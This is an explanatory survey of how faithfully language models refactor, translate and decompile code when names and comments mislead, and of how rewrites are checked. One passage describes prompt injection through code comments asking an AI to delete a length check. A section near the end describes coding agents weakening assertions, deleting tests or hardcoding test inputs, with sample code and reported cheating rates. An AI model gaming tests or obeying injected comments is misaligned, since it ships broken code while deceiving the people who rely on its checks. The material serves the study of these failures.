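# How faithfully language models rewrite code when names, comments and context mislead them

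## What a faithful rewrite is, and what can mislead the model that writes it

Code transformation means rewriting a program into another form that should behave the same. Programmers used to do this by hand or with rule-based tools. They now give much of the work to large language models, neural networks that learn from huge collections of text and source code to continue whatever text they receive. In *The New Compiler Stack*, a survey of 159 studies on language models and compilers, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model is powerful but not perfectly reliable, whereas a traditional compiler is deterministic. Any workflow in which a model edits code directly therefore needs a separate step to validate the result.

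Refactoring is one of four kinds of rewrite that matter here. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, define it as restructuring code to improve its internal quality while preserving what it does. Developers refactor to make code simpler or faster. The rest of the system still calls the refactored code as before, so a changed result is a new bug in software that used to work.

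Translation moves a program from one programming language to another. Much of the demand comes from owners of old C code, because C allows memory errors that attackers can exploit, while the newer language Rust rejects unsafe programs before they run. DARPA's *TRACTOR*, a US Department of Defense research program, aims to automate this translation. One of the teams it funds wants to do so "without sacrificing performance or functionality", according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025). Companies already translate code that they depend on. Google's security team used AI to replace C code in the image-processing library giflib with Rust, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how agents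 helped port the runtime of GitHub's coding assistant to 800,000 lines of production Rust. Other software relies on such components, sometimes on their quirks, and will break if the translation behaves differently.

Deobfuscation tries to undo deliberate changes that make code hard to read. An obfuscator scrambles names, encodes text and makes the order of execution hard to follow, all without changing what the code does. Malware analysts are typical users of deobfuscation. If the readable version behaves differently from the scrambled one, the analyst will describe the malware's behavior incorrectly.

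Decompilation starts from machine code. Compilation discards variable names, data types and much of the program's structure, and many different source programs can compile to the same binary, so no tool can recover the original text with certainty. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists malware analysis, auditing third-party software and maintaining legacy systems among the uses of decompilation, and *REFORGE* (2026) adds interoperability work and software forensics. Errors in the recovered code can be dangerous. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) found publicly disclosed vulnerabilities that had disappeared from the code a model recovered, so an auditor searching that code would miss them.

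### The two kinds of information in code

A machine runs a program, and a person tries to understand it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) traces this idea to the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who asked programmers to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do".

Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues (2020) turned this observation into a theory in *A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints*. They argue that code combines an algorithmic channel, which specifies execution, with a natural-language channel, made up mainly of comments and identifiers (the names a programmer gives to variables, functions, types and fields). The natural-language channel saves readers effort. They don't have to step through the algorithm in a function called `quicksort`, provided that the name is right.

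The theory also has a probabilistic form. Let *l* be the text of a program, including its names and comments, and *m* a possible meaning. For the machine, one meaning has probability 1 once the compiler and platform are fixed. Human readers rarely compute the meaning exactly and instead guess it from cues, so their understanding is a distribution *p*(*m* | *l*). A well-chosen name raises the probability of the correct meaning, and an odd one lowers it. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which misleading landmarks in code led programmers to false first interpretations.

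A compiler mostly ignores the natural language in code. It discards comments and uses a name only to link each use of a variable to its definition. Shen and colleagues call this the identifier's nominal role and distinguish it from its descriptive role for readers. If a tool replaces a name consistently throughout a program, the new name fills the same nominal role and the program runs as before, except in special cases such as code that looks up names while it runs.

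A language model has no such filter. It receives the file as one sequence of text in which a comment and a loop condition arrive in the same form, and either can influence the next word it writes. In this respect, the model is closer to a human reader than to a compiler. Most names in the training data are at least roughly accurate, and Shen and colleagues stress that a model will often do better by exploiting the correlation between names and behavior. Using names becomes a problem when they conflict with what the code does.

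### Two kinds of faithfulness

The first thing to ask of a rewrite is behavioral equivalence. Write *P* for the original program, *P′* for the rewrite, and *D* for the set of inputs on which the original's behavior is defined. The two programs are behaviorally equivalent if

*P′*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*,

where *P*(*x*) stands for everything an outside observer can see when the program runs on *x*: the value it returns, the text it prints, the files it changes, the errors it raises. The restriction to *D* matters most in C and C++. Adding 1 to the largest signed integer is undefined behavior in C, which means that the language standard gives the operation no meaning, and any result of the rewrite is acceptable there. Since *D* is usually too large to try in full, most checks run the two programs on a sample of inputs.

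The definition allows a rewrite to change how the program works internally. Shen and colleagues separate a program's operational behavior (its control flow, data flow and individual operations) from its functionality, the observable mapping from inputs to outputs. Renaming a variable preserves both. A refactoring or translation normally changes the operational behavior and must preserve only the functionality.

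Truthfulness to the reader is a separate requirement, met when the names, comments and documentation in a rewrite correctly describe what the new code does. Running the program can't show whether they do, because the descriptions don't affect how it runs. How much this matters depends on the job. Equivalence comes first in a translation that goes straight into production. A decompiled listing may never run, but an analyst reads it to find out what a binary does, and a wrong function name can defeat that purpose even if every operation is correct.

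### A worked example: `highest_price`

The following Python function has a misleading name. It returns the lowest price in a list.

```python
def highest_price(prices):
    result = prices[0]
    for price in prices:
        if price < result: result = price
    return result
```

Suppose that a developer asks a model to simplify it. One possible answer keeps the behavior and the name:

```python
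def highest_price(prices):
    return min(prices)
```

Another keeps the behavior and corrects the name, in which case every call elsewhere in the program needs the new name too:

```python
def lowest_price(prices):
    return min(prices)
```

A third silently changes the behavior to fit the name:

```python
def highest_price(prices):
    return max(prices)
```

| Rewrite | Result for [30, 10, 20] | Behaves like the original? | Name true of the new code? |
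|---|---|---|---|
| `highest_price`, using `min` | 10 | yes | no |
| `lowest_price`, using `min` | 10 | yes | yes |
| `highest_price`, using `max` | 30 | no | yes |

The `max` version is the dangerous one because its name matches its code, so a reviewer who sees only the new text has no reason to suspect a change. Testing it on [10] or [20, 20] will not reveal the change either, since all three rewrites return the same value as the original for those lists. The test needs a list with two different prices.

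On an empty list, the original function raises an `IndexError`, whereas Python's built-in `min` raises a `ValueError`. Whoever checks the rewrite has to decide beforehand whether a different error type counts as different behavior. The table assumes a non-empty list of numbers.

The `max` version could be a repair if the programmer meant to return the highest price, but the developer asked for a simplification. Casalnuovo and colleagues treat a mismatch between the two channels as a strong sign of confusing or defective code, but the five lines don't show whether the name or the comparison is wrong. Other code may by now depend on getting the lowest price, and the rewrite removes the only evidence that anything was odd. A model that suspects a bug can keep the behavior, report the mismatch, and leave the decision to someone who knows what the function is for.

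A rewrite can also be only partly truthful. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 obfuscated JavaScript in which a repelling force was named `attraction`. The model often kept the wrong name in its code but wrote a correct description, such as "Repulsion force strength", in a comment on the same line. This happened in 15 of the 17 runs scored for it, though Guzmán Lorenzo did the scoring alone and knew which names were false.

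### From missing names to planted instructions

Cues can fail a model in several ways, and the differences affect both how likely the failure is and what might prevent it.

The mildest case is a missing cue. If `highest_price` becomes `f1` and `prices` becomes `v1`, the input contains nothing false, but the model has to work from the operations alone. Compilers and obfuscators produce a lot of such code. Traditional decompilers use placeholders such as `uVar1`, as Liu and colleagues describe, and a reader can see that the original name is gone. Language models tend to replace these placeholders with plausible invented names. A wrong guess then becomes a misleading cue for the next person or model that reads the code.

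An accidentally wrong cue usually comes from neglect. Perhaps `highest_price` returned the highest price until someone reversed the comparison and left the name alone. Comments go stale in the same way, because the program still runs if nobody updates them. In *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to find changes in the history of Apache open-source projects that left a comment inconsistent with its code. Such changes were about 1.5 times as likely as consistent ones to be followed by a commit that introduced a bug. The association was strongest right after the inconsistency appeared and faded with time. This suggests that stale comments are a routine hazard in ordinary, well-kept projects. It does not prove that the comments caused the bugs, because a developer in a hurry may neglect both the comments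 and the code, and GPT-3.5 will have misjudged some of the comments.

A deliberately wrong cue may look exactly like an accidental one, but the cues around it tend to differ. An accident tends to leave one false name among many true ones, which help to expose it. Someone who wants to mislead the model can make the function name, variable names and comments all support the same false reading of the code, and can try alternatives until one works. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, build deliberately wrong cues for testing, including a function named `compute_max` that computes a sum. The surrounding code also matters. In Guzmán Lorenzo's exploratory tests, one model kept false names in obfuscated code but corrected inverted names in readable code, where it could trace the signs in the formulas.

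An embedded instruction is an attempt to change the model's task, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, a comment might tell any AI assistant that rewrites the file to leave out the check on the length of the input. The comment need not say anything false about the code. Understanding the code is no protection, since a model can know exactly what the length check does and still delete it on request. The model has to recognize that text inside the material it is rewriting has no authority over it. Crude attempts may fail. Guzmán Lorenzo planted wrong comments, legal threats and other inert text in one program, and Claude Opus 4.6 dismissed them as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. Seven tests on one program are too few to say how a subtler instruction would fare.

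### Early evidence that names mislead models

Researchers knew that names could mislead neural models of code before anyone used language models to rewrite programs at scale. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked three such models, code2vec, GGNN and GNN-FiLM, on Java and C#. To find the most damaging new name for a variable, they used the model's gradients, which show how its prediction would shift if the name changed. In one example, code2vec correctly labeled a sorting function `sort` with 98.54% confidence. After they renamed one variable from `array` to `ttypes`, the model predicted `contains` with 99.97% confidence, although the function still sorted. The attack produced a label of the attacker's choice up to 89% of the time and some wrong label up to 94% of the time. It required access to the internals of the model or of a similar one.

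Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?*, compared meaningless names with misleading ones by replacing the names in code with either random strings or names shuffled from elsewhere in the code. They used GraphCodeBERT, a model related to CodeBERT. One task was to find the Java function that matched a description among 999 wrong ones, scored by mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the right answer). The score fell from 70.36% with the original names to 17.42% with random names throughout and 17.03% with shuffled ones. Shuffled names were worse on average, but most of the differences were about this small, and random names were worse in one comparison. The researchers trained a separate model on each renamed dataset, so every model had a chance to learn that the names in its data were useless. A model trained on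 code with mostly accurate names has had less chance to learn to disregard a false one. Both studies concern old models, and they measured only labeling functions, filling in a variable, ranking search results and comparing snippets. In a separate case study, Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT review code and propose security fixes, but neither study measured whether false names change the behavior of code that a model rewrites.

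## Checking whether the rewritten program behaves the same

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct. An oracle is often hard to find for new software, because nobody has written down the right answer for every input. A rewrite is easier to judge because the original program still runs, and its output is correct by definition. The tester still has to choose the inputs and decide which outputs to compare, and most of the failures below come from one of these choices.

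The table ranks five oracles by what a pass can establish when the check works as intended.

| Oracle | What a pass establishes | Main cost | How a wrong rewrite gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling | The code obeys the language's rules on syntax and types | Usually seconds or minutes | It compiles and computes the wrong thing |
| Existing tests | The outputs that the tests look at are right for the inputs that the tests use | Little, if the project has tests | No test exercises the changed behavior, or the test ignores the output |
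| Differential fuzzing | The two programs agree on every generated input | A harness that runs both programs, and machine time | The generator never produces an input that exposes the difference |
| Symbolic execution, bounded model checking | The programs agree on every input within a set bound | Solver time, which can grow exponentially | The difference lies outside the bound or in code that the tool leaves out |
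| Full proof | The programs agree on every input that the specification covers | A formal account of both languages, and a great deal of proof work | The specification omits something that matters |

### Compiling and running the existing tests

Compiling the rewritten program catches many faults. In *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection*, Gheyi, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 226 faulty refactorings produced by three Java programming environments, and 185 of them did not compile. The other 41 compiled but changed what the program does. In one of these, the tool moved the expression `x[0]` out of a conditional branch and into the arguments of a function call. Java evaluates arguments before it makes the call, so a program that used to print "ok" for an empty array now stopped with an exception.

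The share of rewrites that compile can be a worthless measure of a model's skill. In *Kaizen*, Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues (2026) used fine-tuned models to translate 16 scientific programs from CUDA, NVIDIA's system for programming graphics processors, to the more portable OpenMP. For two of the programs, up to 94% and 100% of the translations compiled, but none was correct. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap in decompilation.

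One of those two programs, `lif`, simulates neurons that cannot fire again for a short period after each spike. A single statement counts down that period. In one translation, the model deleted this statement along with some unused variables that the researchers had inserted just above it. The translated program compiled and matched the original on the three sets of inputs that the program's developers supply, but its neurons can spike incorrectly on other inputs.

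Existing tests thus check a rewrite at the points that somebody once thought worth checking, usually with a different kind of mistake in mind. Dristi and Dwyer's fuzzing likewise exposed faulty refactorings that the existing tests had let through. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found some remarkable examples among eleven systems that use language models to translate C:

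- The C function `buffer_append_n` adds the first *n* bytes of a string to a buffer. The Rust version from a system called His2Trans ignored *n*, so a request to append one byte of "hello" appended all five. His2Trans had replaced the project's tests with 14 of its own, none of which called the function. The project's own test for it fails on the Rust code.
- SACTOR accepted a broken poker-odds program. The test printed a failure message but then exited with the status code for success, and SACTOR read only the code.
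- C2SaferRust's version of the Unix utility `head` lost 4,095 bytes of the very file that its acceptance test used. The test missed the loss because it sent the output to `/dev/full`, a device on which every write fails.

The expected outputs can be wrong too. A system called AdaTrans compared its translations with recorded outputs for each programming problem, but for 7 of the 100 problems Hassnain tested, the C program does not produce those outputs. Three of the defective translations matched the recorded outputs instead of the C program's. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to record separately who proposes a test input, who determines the expected output, and what validates that output.

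### Differential fuzzing

Differential fuzzing takes every expected answer from the original program. A generator produces inputs, and a harness (a small program that drives the code under test) runs both versions on each input and compares the outputs. Write *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ for the generated inputs, all of them in *D*, the set on which the original's behavior is defined. The rule is:

*P* and *P′* pass as equivalent only if *P′*(*x*ᵢ) = *P*(*x*ᵢ) for every *i* from 1 to *n*.

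Behavioral equivalence requires the original and rewritten programs to give the same output for every input *x* in *D*, so a single mismatch disproves it. A run of *n* tests without a mismatch proves equivalence only if the tests cover all of *D*. For `highest_price`, a generator that produced only one-element lists would never distinguish `min` from `max`, however long it ran, because both return the list's only element.

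Some arithmetic shows how much a clean run is worth. Suppose that a fraction *p* of inputs, drawn the way the generator draws them, leads to a mismatch. The chance that *n* independent draws all miss the problem is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the two programs behave the same on all 2,000 test inputs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true mismatch rate is below about 0.15%. If the rate were higher, a test of 2,000 inputs would find no mismatches less than 5% of the time.

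A failure rate just under 0.15% would satisfy this bound and still produce almost 1,500 wrong answers in a million calls. Random tests are also likely to miss rare failures. If a function goes wrong for exactly one 32-bit integer, 2,000 uniform draws will include that integer in only about one run out of 2 million. The bound also holds only for inputs drawn the way the generator draws them, and real users may send the failing input every day.

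For example, Syzygy, another of the C-to-Rust systems, reports that its translation of the compression program Zopfli passed a million random inputs of between 10 and 10 million characters. If the draws were independent, the mismatch rate for such inputs is probably below 0.0003%. Hassnain then tried an empty input, for which the C program writes a final block and the Rust program writes nothing. More tests from the same generator would not have revealed this difference, because the generator never produced an input shorter than 10 characters.

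Testers therefore add the awkward cases on purpose. Hassnain's scripts try the ends of each integer's range and the numbers next to powers of two, and they feed programs empty, binary and very large files. These inputs are likely to find more bugs than the same number of random ones, but the 0.15% calculation does not apply to them because they are not random draws. Programs that expect structured input need a generator that follows that structure. Ludwig and colleagues use a grammar for this, because if a program rejects every input as malformed, the tests never check its calculations.

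Comparing outputs needs as much care as choosing inputs. When a system called RustMap translated the compression tool bzip2, every file the translated version produced started with 5,000 zero bytes, so the ordinary decompressor rejects them. RustMap's check missed the fault because it first ran the files through a tool that salvages damaged archives. A comparison that is too strict can also reject a correct program, since two correct programs may round decimal numbers differently. Hassnain therefore allowed a relative difference of one part in a million for the systems where this arose.

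### Mismatches that do not count

In C, a mismatch can be a false alarm, because if an input triggers undefined behavior in the original, there is no correct result to compare the rewrite against. A tester who counts such cases will record them as translation errors, and a system that repairs its own output will waste effort reproducing arbitrary behavior.

Hassnain counted a mismatch only if the C program met three conditions on that input:

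1. It passes two sanitizers, compiler options that make a running program report illegal memory accesses and undefined arithmetic, under both GCC and Clang, the two main C compilers.
2. It gives identical results at three levels of optimization. Compilers may assume that undefined behavior never happens, so code that relies on it often changes its result with the optimization level. This catches some reads of uninitialized memory that the sanitizers miss.
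3. It gives identical results whether the type `char` can hold negative numbers or not, a choice that C leaves to the platform.

Hassnain did not count an input if any of these runs failed or timed out. Hassnain also left out inputs that break a condition stated in the original program's names, comments or documentation, and results that the C standard leaves open. These exclusions removed 15 of the 180 candidate defects. Hassnain then removed four that were only hangs or build failures and one whose cause could not be confirmed, which left 160.

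The rule has a large effect. Hassnain ran a fuzzer for 30 seconds on each of 36 defective integer functions from a system called VERT. The fuzzer reported a failure for 24, but only 6 of those were real differences on inputs where the C is well defined.

The rule also favors the translator. C2SaferRust's version of `uniq`, a utility that removes repeated lines, crashes, but Hassnain did not count the crash because the C original performs undefined pointer arithmetic on every input it reads. That is correct by the definition of equivalence, but users may still consider the crash a failure, so a team that plans to deploy a translation should keep a separate list of such cases.

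### Symbolic execution and bounded model checking

Symbolic execution covers many inputs at once by running a program on a symbol such as *n* instead of a number. At each branch, the tool follows both sides and records the condition that leads to each. Every path ends with a formula for the output. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then searches for an *n* on which the original and rewritten programs' formulas differ. A bounded model checker instead unrolls each loop a fixed number of times and turns the program into one large formula. It then uses a solver to search for an input that violates an assertion, for example that the old and new functions return the same value.

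If the solver finds no input on which the two programs differ, they agree on every input within the bound, including any single integer that random testing would almost certainly miss. Even a small bound can be useful, since lists of two numbers are enough to distinguish `min` from `max`. But the number of paths to check grows quickly. Twenty independent branches give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, paths, and a loop adds branches with every pass. To keep this manageable, testers limit the size of the input and replace code outside the function with simplified stand-ins called stubs.

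A stub can hide the difference a tester is looking for. The C library libcsv reads comma-separated files and has an option to distinguish a missing field (`a,,b`) from an empty one in quotation marks (`a,"",b`). It passes the missing field to the calling program as a null pointer. In the translation that GPT-4o wrote for the system RustAssure, the two lines became indistinguishable. RustAssure checks each function by symbolic execution, but its check replaces the calls that pass fields to the calling program with stubs.

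VERT had a more basic problem. It compares each Rust translation with a mechanically converted copy of the C code, partly by using a bounded model checker called Kani. Hassnain found that VERT's Kani script ran the Rust function at the fixed value 12 before choosing a symbolic *n* for the C copy, which kept Kani from ever reaching the assertion that the two agree. The assertion therefore could not fail in any of the 90 passes that VERT had recorded for this check, and 21 of those translations contain defects.

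One of the 21 computes hexagonal numbers. The C function returns *n*(2*n* − 1), but the Rust function adds up the odd numbers 2*i* − 1 for *i* from 1 to *n*, which gives *n*². Making the assertion reachable would not alone have caught this error, because the script allowed only 0 and 1 as values of *n*, and the two formulas agree at both. They first differ at *n* = 2, where the C function returns 6 and the Rust function returns 4.

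A tester can check in a minute whether an assertion is reachable by replacing it with one that is always false. If the model checker still reports success, it never reaches the assertion and so isn't checking it.

### Full proof

A full proof that the two programs behave the same removes the bound. It usually relates matching pieces of the programs by showing that if certain facts about both sets of variables hold before the pieces run, certain other facts hold afterwards. The hard part is finding facts that stay true through every pass of a loop.

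Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, give an example from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set pixel by pixel. The original resets its variables *x* and *y* to zero at the end of one pixel, and the optimized version does so at the start of the next, so their variables differ between pixels. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but its written explanation wrongly stated that *x* and *y* agree every time the outer loop begins. In one run, the original has (0, 0) at that point while the optimized version has (5, 0). When the model had to write its argument in a format that software could check, it gave a correct relation that treats the gap between pixels as a separate case.

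Wang and colleagues tried this format with five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs, written in two small languages they had designed for the purpose. On the first attempt, the checker accepted between 36% and 94% of the proofs, depending on the model. After the models revised their proofs using its error reports, the overall share rose from 56.4% to 80%, and the two strongest models passed 97%. An accepted proof may still contain steps that the model assumed and left to the solver. On the tasks that GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Luna both solved, such assumptions covered 7% of the program statements for Sol and 77% for Luna. Proofs about C, Java and Python need an exact account of far more features, because those languages are much larger.

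Even a sound proof may not prove the right thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof applies only to the model of the program and the specification it uses. A proof that `min` matches the loop in `highest_price` on every non-empty list would be sound, but it would not cover the empty list, on which the two raise different errors.

The largest recent body of machine-checked proofs covers security properties rather than equivalence. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved such properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the code exits without a crash, memory error or failed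 assertion at 239 points where test programs call into the libraries. The proofs hold for inputs under 64 megabytes in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

Proving that a program never crashes does not show that it behaves the same as another program. The `min` and `max` versions of `highest_price` both run without crashing on every non-empty list of numbers, so both would pass. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The 123 proofs do show that models can now produce formal proofs about real compiled code at a scale that was out of reach when such work took experts years. They also suggest a way to prove equivalence. A test program could run the old and new code on the same input and assert that the outputs match. A proof that this assertion never fails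 would establish equivalence for every input within the size limit. This would probably be harder than proving the absence of crashes, because the proof would have to follow both calculations to their results.

### The re-test of C-to-Rust translators

Hassnain's study, published in November 2026, is the best available evidence on how these oracles perform in practice. It covers 34 systems that use a language model to translate C into Rust and report a success rate from an automatic check. Of these, 25 run the translation on some inputs and have the model repair it based on the results. Only six of the 25 report a success rate on inputs that were not used during repair. Only one of the 34 tested its check on translations known to be wrong.

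Runnable versions of both the original C and the Rust translations had been released for eleven systems. Hassnain ran both on generated inputs, compared every output and applied the rule on undefined behavior. The re-test found defective translations from all eleven systems, with 160 defects in 126 translations. A defect here is one faulty mechanism, however many inputs expose it. Of the 160, 93 cause wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs, and another 54 appear only on malformed or extreme inputs. In 12 others, the Rust follows a bug fix or a recorded answer instead of the C. The last defect concerns an operation on negative numbers.

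The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations, including 56 with at least one outright error. In 81 cases the check, in the form its developers released, did not compare the two programs on any input that exposes the defect. Three of the remaining five slipped through because the check ran such an input but looked at only part of the result. Seven systems account for all 86:

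| System | Its own check | Translations re-tested | Defective | Defective and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERT | Fuzzer and bounded model checker | 305 | 48 | 48 |
| ACTOR | Hidden tests from a benchmark | 149 | 36 | 26 |
| SACTOR | The C project's end-to-end tests | 34 | 5 | 5 |
| C2SaferRust | End-to-end tests of Unix utilities | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| His2Trans | Project tests | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| RustMap | Functional tests | 94 | 14 | 1 |
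| AdaTrans | Example tests, then fuzzing | 100 | 9 | 1 |

The rows can't be used to rank the translators, because the programs differ greatly in size and the re-test was more thorough for some translators than for others. But they show that a highly ranked check can perform badly. VERT had a model checker, yet it accepted every defective translation that Hassnain found in its release. FLOURINE, which relies on differential fuzzing, correctly rejected all six of its defective files, but its developers then released them as successes.

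About half of ACTOR's defects come from parsing numbers. The C functions accept " 12" with a leading space and read 3.14 as the integer 3, but Rust's standard parser rejects both. Whether this difference matters depends on who supplies the input, but a user of the original program may well rely on it.

The exact totals depend on some judgment. An AI assistant grouped the mismatches into defects, and an author checked a sample of 12 without seeing the assistant's labels. They agreed on the cause of all nine defects in the sample but disagreed on two decisions about whether to count a case. The finding that all eleven systems released defective code is much firmer, because every counted defect comes with an input that anyone can run. Hassnain could not re-test 23 systems, so it is unknown how common such defects are among them.

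### Measuring the harness with planted bugs

When the harness finds no errors, the rewrite may be correct or the harness may be weak. A tester can check the harness by planting bugs and counting how many it finds, which is called mutation testing. Hassnain took translations that agreed with the C source and changed one thing at a time, such as turning `<` into `<=`, replacing a plus with a minus, or changing a constant by one. The harness's score is the share of these altered programs on which it reports a wrong output or a crash.

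The share of planted bugs caught ranged from 20% for C2SaferRust's Unix utilities to 91% for the one small library that a system called PtrTrans had released. The number of test cases did not predict this share well. The harness for the Unix utilities ran 8,574 cases and caught a fifth of 1,892 planted bugs, while the one for FLOURINE's integer functions used at most 2,000 inputs per function and caught 88% of 632. Much of the difference comes from code that the tests never ran. Of the 935 missed bugs in the Unix utilities that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, 619 were in code that none of the inputs reached. The nine defects found in those utilities are therefore a minimum, and finding none would have been only weak evidence that the rewritten utilities behaved the same.

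Planted bugs are an imperfect test of a harness. Even a perfect harness may not catch every planted bug, because some changes don't affect the program's behavior. Swapped operators are also unlike many of the mistakes that models make, such as ignoring an argument or dropping a statement. For a test of misleading names, it makes sense to plant the behavior that the false name suggests. For example, if the name `highest_price` is misleading, the harness should flag a version that uses `max`.

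### Language models as judges

Asking a second model whether a rewrite preserves behavior is quick and needs no harness. In April 2026, Gheyi and colleagues asked several models whether each of their 226 faulty refactorings compiled and behaved like the original program. A model that answered that the behavior had changed also had to write a test that gives different results on the two versions, and its answer counted only if the test worked.

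| Model | All 226 faulty refactorings | 185 compilation errors | 41 behavior changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 100% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 94.7% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.5% | 77.8% | 92.7% |

Every refactoring in this set is faulty, so the figures only measure how many bad rewrites a model catches. The researchers used a separate set of 50 correct refactorings to measure how often models reject good ones. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly rejected seven and GPT-5.4 rejected two, although GPT-5.4 had a higher reasoning setting for this test.

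GPT-5.4 made 66 errors over five rounds. In 46 of them, the new program did not compile, but the model reported either a change in behavior (30 times) or no problem (16 times). Running a compiler would catch these 46 errors. The other 20 involved real changes in behavior. The model labeled the behavior unchanged in 10, reported a nonexistent compilation error in 4, and wrote an ineffective test in 6. When randomness was removed from GPT-5.4's output, its score on behavior changes fell from 92.7% to 58.5%.

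The conditions were also easy, because the programs had between 3 and 28 lines and the models may have been trained on some of the bug reports behind them, which go back to 2005. GPT-5.4 was also tested on 44 refactorings in large projects, given only the changed lines and a little surrounding code, and it answered "unknown" for 18 of them.

Other tests suggest that strong models judge short programs well, but that overall scores can be misleading. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,500 pairs of short Python programs, half of them equivalent. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly when told to reason step by step, and 88% when it was not. GPT-4.1-nano scored 55% because it called nearly every pair different, so it was right about 99% of the pairs that differ but only 12% of those that are equivalent. Mistral-Small-24B judged 95% of the pairs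 correctly, but when told that two programs differ and asked which of the listed changes was responsible, it answered correctly only 54% of the time.

A judge reads the same text as the model that wrote the rewrite, so a misleading name may mislead both. If the name `highest_price` leads one model to write `max`, it may lead another to approve it. A test suite avoids this problem because it runs the code. The published accuracy figures provide little evidence about this risk. Gheyi and colleagues removed all comments from their examples. When they added harmless comments, unused variables and similar material to the original programs, GPT-5.4's score barely changed, from 93.8% to 94.2%, but none of the additions was designed to suggest something false about the code.

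If a model reports that the two programs behave differently and supplies an input that shows it, anyone can check by running both programs on that input. A verdict of "equivalent" deserves less trust because it comes with no such evidence, and the Mandelbrot example shows that a convincing explanation may contain a false step. A model is therefore more useful for proposing inputs to a differential fuzzer than for giving the final approval.

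### Tests that the agent can change

All of these checks assume that the system producing the rewrite cannot tamper with them. A coding agent often has write access to the whole project, tests included, and may have orders to keep working until the tests pass. It could then weaken an assertion or delete a failing test. It could also leave the tests alone and write code that recognizes their inputs:

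```python
def highest_price(prices):
    if prices == [30, 10, 20]: return 10
    return max(prices)
```

This version passes the one test that would have revealed the problem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks rather than on code rewriting in particular. In December 2026, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

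An honest agent can produce a milder form of the same problem. If it repeatedly repairs its code against the same few inputs, the code will come to fit those inputs whether or not it is correct on others. For the final comparison, the tester should therefore use held-out inputs, along with copies of the original program and the harness that the agent could not edit.

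## Building misleading versions of a program and scoring the result

A harness can show that a rewrite is wrong, but not that a misleading name caused the error. The model might have made the same mistake with accurate names. To find out, a tester gives the model several versions of one program that differ only in their names or comments, and compares how often the rewrites are correct. The procedure has six steps:

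1. Choose programs that the model is unlikely to have memorized.
2. Make matched versions of each program, with original, neutral and misleading names. Do the same for comments.
3. Run every version to confirm that it still behaves like the original.
4. Ask for the same rewrite of each version several times, in a fresh session each time.
5. Check every rewrite with the same oracle and the same held-out inputs.
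6. Compare the versions program by program.

### Choosing programs that the model has not memorized

If a model saw a program in training, it may recognize the names and reproduce a solution it remembers. Renaming then removes the cue for that memory as well as information about what the code does, so part of the drop in score would not occur on new code. Memory can also hide the harm of a false name, because a model that recognizes a textbook sorting algorithm by its loops may translate it correctly whatever the names suggest.

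In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked nine models to predict the output of Python programs before and after renaming variables. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems, Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1%, while GPT-5.2 went from 97.1% to 98.5%. The benchmark came out in 2024 and both models in late 2025, so it may have been in either model's training data. Gemini 3 may depend heavily on names, or the renaming may have interrupted its recall of the benchmark, and it is hard to separate these effects afterwards.

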